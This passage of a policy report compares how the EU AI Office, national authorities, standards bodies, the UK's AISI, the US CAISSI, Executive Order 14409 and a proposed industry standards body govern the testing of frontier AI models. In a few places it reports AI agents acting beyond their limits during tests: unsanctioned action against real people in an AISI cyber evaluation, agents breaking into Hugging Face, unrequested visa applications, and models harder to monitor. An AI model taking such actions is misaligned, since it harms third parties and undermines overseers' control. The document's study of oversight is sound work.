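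The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added detailed rules and entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand a model's source code and weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It can ask to inspect the computers that run the model and may demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the examiners are doing.

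The Commission can therefore already enforce Sam Altman's promise of "employee-like access" for outside assessors. OpenAI can refuse a request from Transluce, but if the Commission requests the same material under Article 92, the company must provide it by a set deadline or risk a fine.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It may choose them through an open call, keep a standing list, or take them directly from the scientific panel. Before appointing an expert, it must consider whether the expert shares ownership, staff or resources with a developer, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object that an expert lacks independence or competence, but it cannot veto the appointment.

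The 12-month rule deals with testers who want a company to invite them back, but it may leave the Commission short of experts. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have recent or current agreements with leading developers. The regulation requires the Commission to consider such ties but does not exclude everyone who has them, so the Commission will have to decide how much independence to give up for experience.

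*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers who break their obligations or refuse access face fines of up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, it can block a model before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and an initial examination indicates an infringement of the Act.

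The Commission has no duty to use these powers to intervene on any particular model. A developer can release a model without waiting for an official to test it. Under DORA, by contrast, the authority decides when a bank must undergo a test.

### The first months of enforcement

In late August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. In one set of questions, the Office asked about safety, security and the monitoring of models after release, and specifically about independent external evaluations. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

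In September the Commission said it was building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). By November it had sent both companies further questions about their safety incidents, asking how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

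No public report shows that the Commission has used Article 92 or fined a model developer under the Act. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, urged the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories included three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

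The criticism is fair, though four months is a short time to judge a regulator by. A request about external evaluations is also a sensible start, because the answers should show how often developers rely on the Code's exceptions.

### Thirty-six people

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that carries out the evaluations had 36 staff when the powers took effect. The AI Office as a whole employed more than 125 people in September 2025 and planned to add 35 by the end of that year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, but it has well over 100 responsibilities.

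Recruitment has been slow. Recent advertisements offered lightly taxed salaries of roughly $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn seven figures. Recruits must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. Some candidates took other jobs while their applications were being processed. The post of lead scientific adviser, for which applications closed in December 2024, was still vacant the following September.

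Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to the post and can call on a scientific panel of 60 experts. The European Commission pays panel members for the tasks the office gives them, which adds expertise without adding permanent staff.

A unit of 36 people could review test plans and question evaluators during their work, as the officials who oversee TIBER-EU tests do. It is too small to repeat METR's work at Anthropic for every developer and every risk, because that work took the equivalent of two and a half people eleven weeks and covered one question at one company.

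### National authorities for high-risk systems

Article 70 requires each member state to designate at least one notifying authority, which approves independent assessors, and at least one market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale. If a country has several market surveillance authorities, one must act as the single point of contact. The authorities must be impartial and have adequate money, equipment and expert staff.

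Market surveillance authorities can inspect a provider's documents, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. Anybody who suspects a breach can complain to them.

Member states have organised this work very differently. Cyprus gave all the roles to its communications commissioner, while Ireland designated 15 existing bodies for market surveillance alone. A Dutch bill of April 2026 would divide the work among ten authorities, including the central bank, which wrote a forerunner of TIBER-EU. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of national plans just before the deadline, found that countries tended to centralise the approval of assessors but spread market surveillance across several bodies.

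Most countries missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for designating their authorities. On 17 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, counted nine states that had designated both kinds of authority. Another 12 had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities, and six had designated no authority. In November, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026) relayed a Politico report that 16 of the 27 states were still late. Ten of them had made only provisional choices, and Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had made none.

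The two counts conflict over Hungary, where the Future of Life Institute cites a 2025 government decree that names both authorities. The counts may be based on different definitions of a designation. On either count, fewer than half of the member states had complied, and the November count came 15 months after the deadline. The Commission can take noncompliant states to court, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, has asked it to start proceedings.

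The damage is limited for now because the main rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). But the Act's bans on certain uses of AI and its transparency rules already apply, and a country without an authority has nobody clearly in charge of enforcing them.

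### Notified bodies and self-assessment

A notified body is an organisation that a member state has approved to check products against EU law. These bodies already inspect medical devices and lifts. To qualify under the AI Act, an organisation applies to the notifying authority in its country and describes the assessments and types of system it wants to handle. It normally attaches a certificate from the national accreditation body.

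The notifying authority checks the applicant's competence, insurance and independence from the companies it would assess. It then informs the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited, or two months if the authority relied on other evidence. If nobody objects, the applicant can begin work, and the authority continues to monitor it. The Code of Practice has no process this formal for admitting testers, and the developer decides whether an evaluator is qualified.

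Most providers of high-risk systems will never need an outside assessment by a notified body. The Act requires one for some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, and for AI in products that already need an outside check under other EU laws. Other providers assess their own systems under a procedure called internal control. A company that makes a hiring program, for instance, checks its own quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration that the program complies, and puts it on sale. Providers of biometric systems can do the same if they have fully applied the relevant European standards.

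The Act's preamble explains that the role of product certifiers is limited, at least in the initial phase, because they had little experience with AI. Giving them a larger role risked a backlog, since the inspectors needed for the work did not yet exist. As a result, most high-risk systems will have their first independent check after they are sold, if a market surveillance authority decides to inspect them.

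A provider that needs a notified body usually pays for one of its own choice, from anywhere in the EU. Providers can therefore shop around for a lenient body, which is also why evaluators chosen by AI developers are suspect. However, the notifying authority can suspend or withdraw its approval of a body that becomes too lenient.

### Who writes the technical detail

The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems. A system must be accurate, robust and secure, and its provider must test it against metrics that are set in advance and suit its purpose. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. The Commission requests these from CEN and CENELEC, two private associations whose members are national standards bodies. If the Commission then lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act.

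In practice, CEN and CENELEC therefore write many of the rules. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025. The drafters missed that date, and in late 2025 they adopted emergency measures, hoping to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The delay was one of the Commission's chief reasons for proposing to postpone the high-risk rules, since companies would otherwise have had to comply with requirements that nobody had yet specified.

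In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members on the drafting committee and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. The group has a cause to promote, and nobody can tell from a headcount who won which argument. But the work is mostly unpaid and takes years, which suits organisations that can lend an engineer for that long. Companies also know best which tests are feasible, so the remedy may be to pay other people to take part rather than exclude companies.

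If the standards are late or inadequate, the Act allows the Commission to adopt its own "common specifications" under certain conditions. So far the Commission has preferred to wait for the standards.

None of this work will produce a red-team protocol for frontier models, because the 2023 request covers only high-risk systems. The Act provides for an eventual harmonised standard for general-purpose models and allows developers to rely on the Code of Practice until one exists.

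### Does the EU own the rules for AI red-teaming?

Set against the eight tasks, the Act divides the work as follows:

| Task | Models with systemic risk | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | Outside experts wrote the Code; each developer sets its own risk limits | CEN and CENELEC draft standards; the Commission decides whether to list them |
| Decide who undergoes a test, and when | The Act and the Code, subject to two exceptions | The Act |
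| Admit testers | The developer, using the Code's criteria | Notifying authorities, where a notified body is needed |
| Choose the tester | The developer; the Commission for its own evaluations | Usually the provider assesses itself |
| Pay | The developer supplies computing power, and the Code is silent on fees; the Commission pays its own experts | The provider |
| Secure access | The Commission, backed by fines | Market surveillance authorities |
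| Receive the results | The AI Office gets the developer's report | The provider; authorities can demand the documents |
| Act on them | The developer first, then the Commission | The provider first, then national authorities |

For models, the Commission is strong in the lower half of the table, where voluntary schemes are weakest. Unlike an embedded evaluator, it can fine OpenAI or demand its source code. Developers still largely control the upper half, and there is no common test protocol. Two developers could follow the Code and test whether their models help to make a biological weapon, yet use different questions, amounts of computing power and limits. Both could then declare the risk acceptable, and the AI Office would struggle to tell which model was safer.

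This flexibility is defensible because a fixed set of questions would soon be out of date, and developers could train their models to pass it. The Code's requirement to use state-of-the-art methods becomes stricter as the methods improve, without anyone having to amend the text.

But a protocol does not have to fix the questions. TIBER-EU fixes the procedure, including the points at which an official must agree, and leaves the choice of attacks open. An AI version could turn the Code's 20 days into a real minimum and require the AI Office to approve the evaluator and the plan. The EU has a supervisor and a code for AI red-teaming, but on these points it does not yet have a rule owner like the one for European banks.

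Article 56 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission write common rules for these duties if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate. The Commission judged the Code adequate in August 2025, so to get stricter requirements it would have to reverse that judgment or persuade the signatories to accept a stricter version. The new test environments may have an effect sooner. Once officials begin examining models there, developers will want to know which tests the Commission runs and how long it spends on them, and will probably run the same tests beforehand.

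## Government testing institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States

The British and American governments each run an institute that tests frontier models, often before the public can use them. Neither institute can stop a release or compel a company to hand over a model, whereas the European Commission can now do both. But the institutes have been testing frontier models for longer than the Commission has, so they are obvious candidates to own the common rules.

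The British institute is the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which has had three names in three years. Neither has its own statute. Their governments created them by executive decision and have since changed their names and priorities the same way.

### A team inside a British ministry

In 2023 the British government set up a taskforce on frontier AI, with an initial £100 million in funding. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. At an international summit at Bletchley Park that November, the government announced that the taskforce would become a lasting institution, the AI Safety Institute.

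The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and is not a separate legal entity. This helped it start quickly, because it did not need an act of Parliament. Ministers can also change its focus without Parliament's approval. In February 2025 a new government replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security" and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

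AISI tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological misuse, how well they can act on their own, and whether their safeguards work. By 2025 it employed more than 100 technical staff, about three times as many people as the European Commission's evaluation unit had when its powers took effect.

The institute also publishes some of its tools, including an open-source framework for evaluating language models. AISI has since added optstop, a program that continues a test where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are already precise. Evaluators who adopt these tools also adopt some of AISI's methods. This is probably as close as AISI comes to owning rules, and it depends on other testers choosing to use the software.

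### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute shortly after an executive order on AI in October 2023. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In August 2024 the institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

President Trump rescinded the Biden order on the day he returned to office in January 2025, but the institute remained. That June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI later renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to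 reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications and non-statutory documents, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CAISI became CAISSI as a result.

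The centre's duties have changed more than the latest renaming suggests. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. The centre leads unclassified evaluations of national-security risks and concentrates on "demonstrable" ones, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It must also look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models, guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and help secure American dominance of international standards. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) put AI adoption across the US economy first among the centre's focus areas.

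The centre is therefore supposed to find faults in American models and to help American companies sell them abroad. Testing can help sales, because buyers may prefer products that a competent government has tested. But a damaging report on an American model would fulfil the first duty while hurting sales, and no statute specifies which duty the centre's director should put first.

The U.S. centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). That would put AISI's budget at roughly $80 million.

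| | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Government decision; no statute of its own | Government decision; no statute of its own |
| Parent | DSIT | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Annual budget | About $80 million, implied by the Associated Press | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | A small team under an acting director |
| Source of access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
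| Publication | Results on named models; a report on its own testing incident | Assessments of Chinese models up to summer 2026; joint guidance in October |
| Power over developers | None | None |

### Access by agreement

Both institutes depend on voluntary agreements with developers. The British government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, all of which include a commitment to work with AISI. A separate partnership with Google DeepMind provides for shared data and joint publications. Its subjects include ways of monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Such memoranda record intentions, and a government would normally struggle to enforce one in court.

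The American centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its partners on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

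This access is good, and it partly addresses developers' worry about leaks. A company that hesitates to send a model without safeguards to a small nonprofit may be willing to let officials with security clearances examine it in a secure building. In this respect, the institutes already work much as a statutory tester would.

A government institute cannot fine a company that refuses to cooperate. Like a private tester, it could lose access after an unwelcome result or receive the next model too late to test it properly. Not every developer takes part, either. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that NIST's earlier agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, left out other frontier companies and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The May agreements covered more companies, but Meta was not among those named.

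Neither institute needs an agreement to test a model that anyone can download. In 2026 the American centre assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, both from Chinese companies that release their models openly. The centre and AISI also jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before its planned open release, and found that its cyber abilities trailed those of leading American models. Voluntary access has the odd result that developers who publish their models are more exposed to government testing than those who keep them private and can negotiate access.

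The American government has some leverage as a customer. The centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI during procurement. A department could refuse to buy a model that performed badly. That might matter to a company with large government contracts, but it would not stop anyone else from using the model.

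### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created another route for testing models before release and gave the main role to a different agency (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for access.

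The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects sensitive government systems, decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". Developers may then do three things under the framework:

- ask the government whether a model they are developing qualifies
- give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners
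- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure

The 30 days therefore come before a limited early release to selected organisations, which may itself come some time before the public release. They are also a maximum, so an American developer could give the government only a weekend and still comply with the order. European banks must give their red teams at least 12 weeks. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that industry representatives had opposed a longer period because it would slow product releases.

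The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. It does not name CAISI, and NIST's director is only one of several officials whom the three departments must consult, even though CAISI had announced new testing agreements four weeks earlier. The order covers only cyber abilities, so CAISI kept the biological and chemical work. A developer must now deal with two federal bodies for cyber tests.

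According to the Congressional Research Service, a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers stayed out, officials defined a covered model too narrowly, or the review was too short. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that federal systems holding sensitive model details could attract attackers.

According to the same analysis, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. Companies deciding whether to volunteer will know this, and some may cooperate because they fear harsher measures. That would improve the government's access to models but make the scheme less voluntary than its text implies. The suspension could also discourage a company from showing the government a model that it might then have to withdraw.

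The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to the NSA's director both helping to set the classified threshold and deciding which models cross it, because no outside expert can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first and that cleared agencies keep the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, which currently have no public definition.

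These research centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. They do depend on the government, and those the federation names already work with the agencies that run the scheme. They could probably tell the NSA that its benchmark was faulty, but they seem less likely to tell the public that the government had approved a dangerous model.

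### What the institutes publish

In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why the American centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing research altogether.

The second claim is a little too broad. On 16 October the centre, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents break out of their limits during training or testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained it before the agents resume work, and notify the government. The centre based the practices partly on its own experience of running secure tests.

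This guidance is useful, and the sort of text a rule owner would write, but it contains no information about particular models. The three 2026 assessments mentioned above were all of Chinese models, and the results of many of the centre's 40-odd evaluations remain unpublished. In late 2024, by contrast, the British and American institutes published the results of joint pre-release tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

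AISI continues to publish results on named models, and has also disclosed an embarrassing accident of its own. During a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took what AISI called "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. AISI reported what it had found and how it was responding. The incident shows that a government tester needs safety rules too, and that someone else should be able to check whether it follows them. Anthropic and OpenAI have had similar accidents, so this one is not evidence that AISI is unusually careless.

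AISI publishes findings as a matter of practice, but no statute requires it to do so or protects it if a minister or developer wants a finding withheld. The American centre also used to be open, but it stopped, which did not require a new law.

Even a well-funded tester would have trouble deciding what to report about AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and can miss a serious mistake along the way. A common rule could require developers to give testers the full record of an agent's steps, which each institute now has to negotiate for.

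### A director fired within days

The American centre has had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, who announced the May agreements, resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as the centre's acting director.

In November two former government officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. The claim therefore rests on these two sources, though both knew of the continuing conversations. An informal arrangement is also hard to confirm or disprove because there may be no public order establishing it.

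Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that displease technology companies. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, sees a broader move to treat model safety as a national-security matter, which brings secrecy and draws attention away from privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

Others think the centre might gain from the arrangement. A small office in the Commerce Department is easy to ignore, while one that advises the president's staff might get more attention and possibly more money. Chief executives are also likely to respond faster to the White House than to NIST. The early history of AISI supports this view. Its predecessor had a chair who reported to the prime minister and a budget many times larger than CAISI's, and British officials gained access to leading models without a law requiring it.

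The British taskforce was building a new institution with the prime minister's public support, whereas the American request went to a centre that had a temporary head and was already publishing less. Its officials are therefore badly placed to resist pressure. The extra money is so far only a hope. Influence would be worth having if the centre could still publish results that the White House disliked, but nobody has announced a safeguard to protect its ability to do so.

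OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so it is unlikely to oppose government testing altogether. But a better-funded centre without powers would suit the companies, which could cite its tests and remain free to ignore the results.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. It answers to him and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other three leaders head the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel office and research at the Department of War. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which houses the government's main AI testing centre.

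The Force has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter, which would make the deadline 12 February 2027. If the period began with Trump's announcement, the deadline is 1 February.

At its first meeting, the Force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The Force did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites. Emil Michael, one of its vice-chairs, will build a system for developers to warn the government early about hacks, breaches and similar problems.

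Clayton may want that system to be compulsory. MeriTalk (2026) reports that he raised the possibility of mandatory reporting after Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August. He also said a company is responsible if its product hacks a website.

By early December the Force had announced no formal recommendations, but it had begun to supervise promises that companies had already made. On 3 December its members met companies that had signed the White House Accord and set dates by which the companies would hire outside auditors and convene board committees, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

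The private auditors could leave CAISI with even less to do. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked in the Associated Press report what role government testing would play if the largest companies also hired their own evaluators. The centre could write the standard for those auditors and test models itself when their work looked weak, but nobody has given it that task so far.

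### Proposals for a statute

British ministers have promised since 2024 to fix some of these weaknesses. That July, the government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its legislative plans, that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. In November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not manage day to day.

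The UK government's AI update of 7 September 2026 still listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

The committee's plan does not require AISI to become that regulator. A regulator for all of AI would have to cover hiring software and police cameras as well as frontier models, and AISI has little experience with the first two. If AISI could fine the companies it tests, they might become more guarded with its staff. It would be simpler for the regulator to hold the powers and call on AISI for technical work.

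The FRONTIER Act before Congress includes third-party evaluation among its principles, according to Crowell & Moring. The Congressional Research Service also lists a bill that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, and a discussion draft on security testing and transparency. Any of these could increase testing but leave the centre's own position unsettled, unless Congress addressed it explicitly.

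A law guaranteeing a testing institute's access and independence could be fairly short. It would require developers to provide models and records by a set date, give the institute's head a fixed term, and make the institute publish its findings after removing dangerous details. It would also forbid ministers to edit the conclusions. Britain already has something similar for economic forecasts. The Office for Budget Responsibility has a statutory duty to act impartially and a legal right to government information, although the Treasury funds it.

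Funding is harder to guarantee by law than powers are. AISI has plenty of technical staff but no legal powers, while the European Commission's AI Office has legal powers but too few technical staff. Test methods also need to change faster than a statute can, so legislators would do better to set out the institute's rights and duties in law and let it choose its own methods.

### The international network

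The institutes have been comparing methods through an international network since November 2024. Its founding members were nine countries and the European Union. It was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In December 2025 DSIT said the network would help its members develop rigorous and practical ways to test advanced AI.

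The network has standardised very little so far. NIST reports that it published a list of key practices and open questions in the measurement of AI, and members met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue that work. The practices are voluntary, and the open questions show that even specialists do not yet agree on some of the methods.

That is a reasonable way to begin, because a common standard built on poor measurements would spread the errors. The network may also help some technical cooperation continue despite political obstacles. AISI and the American centre did their joint assessment of Kimi K3 that July, after the centre had lost its first director of the year and while the centre's instructions called for American dominance of international standards.

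The network has no equivalent of the attestation that lets one European financial authority rely on another's test. Microsoft, for example, has separate agreements with the two institutes, according to its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. Before a shared test could satisfy both governments, they would have to agree on how long it should last, which version of the model the testers should receive, and who may read the results.

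## An industry-funded standards body modelled on FINRA

AI developers have the money and engineers that CAISSI lacks. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that developers pay for a new American body to test frontier models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates securities brokers in the United States. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry, usually under a government regulator. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a similar body with no government regulator above it.

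### How FINRA works

FINRA is a nonprofit company with more than 3,000 member firms that trade shares and bonds. It took its present form in 2007, but the arrangement dates from 1938, when Congress allowed brokers' associations to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator.

To register, an association must satisfy the SEC that it can enforce securities law and its own rules against its members. The Securities Exchange Act also requires it to give members a fair say in choosing its directors, to use a fair procedure when disciplining members, and to avoid rules that burden competition unnecessarily. With narrow exceptions, a broker that deals with the public must belong to such an association.

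FINRA drafts its own rules and files them with the SEC, which publishes each proposal, takes comments and decides whether to approve it. Some routine changes, such as new fees, can take effect as soon as FINRA files them. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

FINRA costs more than $1 billion a year to run. Its member firms pay most of this, mainly through charges based on their revenue, trading and staff numbers. Its by-laws require more public governors than industry governors on the board. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from a medium-sized firm and three from large firms.

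FINRA's examiners visit every firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. A broker who refuses to hand over records or give testimony can lose the right to work in the industry. FINRA can also fine, suspend or expel a firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

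### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis wants a federally overseen body whose board includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, though he doesn't say how many seats the developers would hold. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would have to attract leading researchers and pay for large-scale tests.

The body would write the test protocols and work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on tests relevant to national security. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, attempts by AI agents to bypass safeguards, and signs of deception. The body would update its tests, perhaps every quarter. Developers would advise on the early tests, but the body would eventually write its own secret tests so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

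A developer would count as a "Frontier Lab" if its model reached certain scores on benchmarks that the body chose and updated. The EU's AI Act relies instead on the amount of computation used in training. Benchmarks are a better guide to danger, since an efficient developer may reach a dangerous ability with less computation. But someone, presumably the developer, would have to run the benchmarks before anyone knew whether a model needed a review.

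At first, Frontier Labs would voluntarily share their models for review up to 30 days before release. Like the 30 days in Executive Order 14409, this seems to be a maximum. Once the protocol had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass it before being deployed in the American market. This requirement could cover foreign models and models that anyone can download, while weaker models from start-ups and universities would remain exempt. Making the protocol compulsory would need a law or some other federal action, because a private body cannot bar models from the market on its own authority.

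A review shortly before public launch would also come too late to prevent incidents during a developer's own tests, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hassabis does suggest that the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough, which goes well beyond anything FINRA does.

### How the federal layer dropped out

White House officials considered a public-private AI regulator and drafted an executive order, according to reporting relayed by 李 (2026) in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

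OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

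These details come from unnamed sources, and Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that her publication had not verified them independently. As 李 describes the plan, the Authority would:

- support outside testing of models before release
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises
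- certify independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. Some members thought CAISSI had too few resources and wanted to add tests to its programme, but nobody had settled how to divide the work.

The group was also considering people to lead the Authority, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISSI. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano would bring expertise that the Authority needs, but METR has a stake in who may act as an auditor, although it sells no tests to the public, and Christiano already has a role at one of the founders.

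The Authority is best treated as a plan for now. OpenAI's September statement describes work in progress, and an account of a working group choosing the Authority's chief executive does not show that the institution is functioning. Even the founders may want something stronger. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that on 30 November Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would let the government block unsafe models.

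### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, five days after the report on the Authority, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate agreement with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", though most people call it the White House Accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it although their chief executives had opposed the draft order.

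The Accord relies on four layers of supervision, judging by the milestones that CNA reported after the White House meeting of 3 December:

| Layer | What it should do | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' alignment in critical areas and stop them from entering computer systems in unexpected ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
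| Internal team | Monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Monitor model safety from outside | 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Review compliance with the Accord | Companies "will aim to" hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

Companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards in place, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing what standards it will audit against. The standards are also internal, and if each company writes its own, a clean audit report could mean something different for each company.

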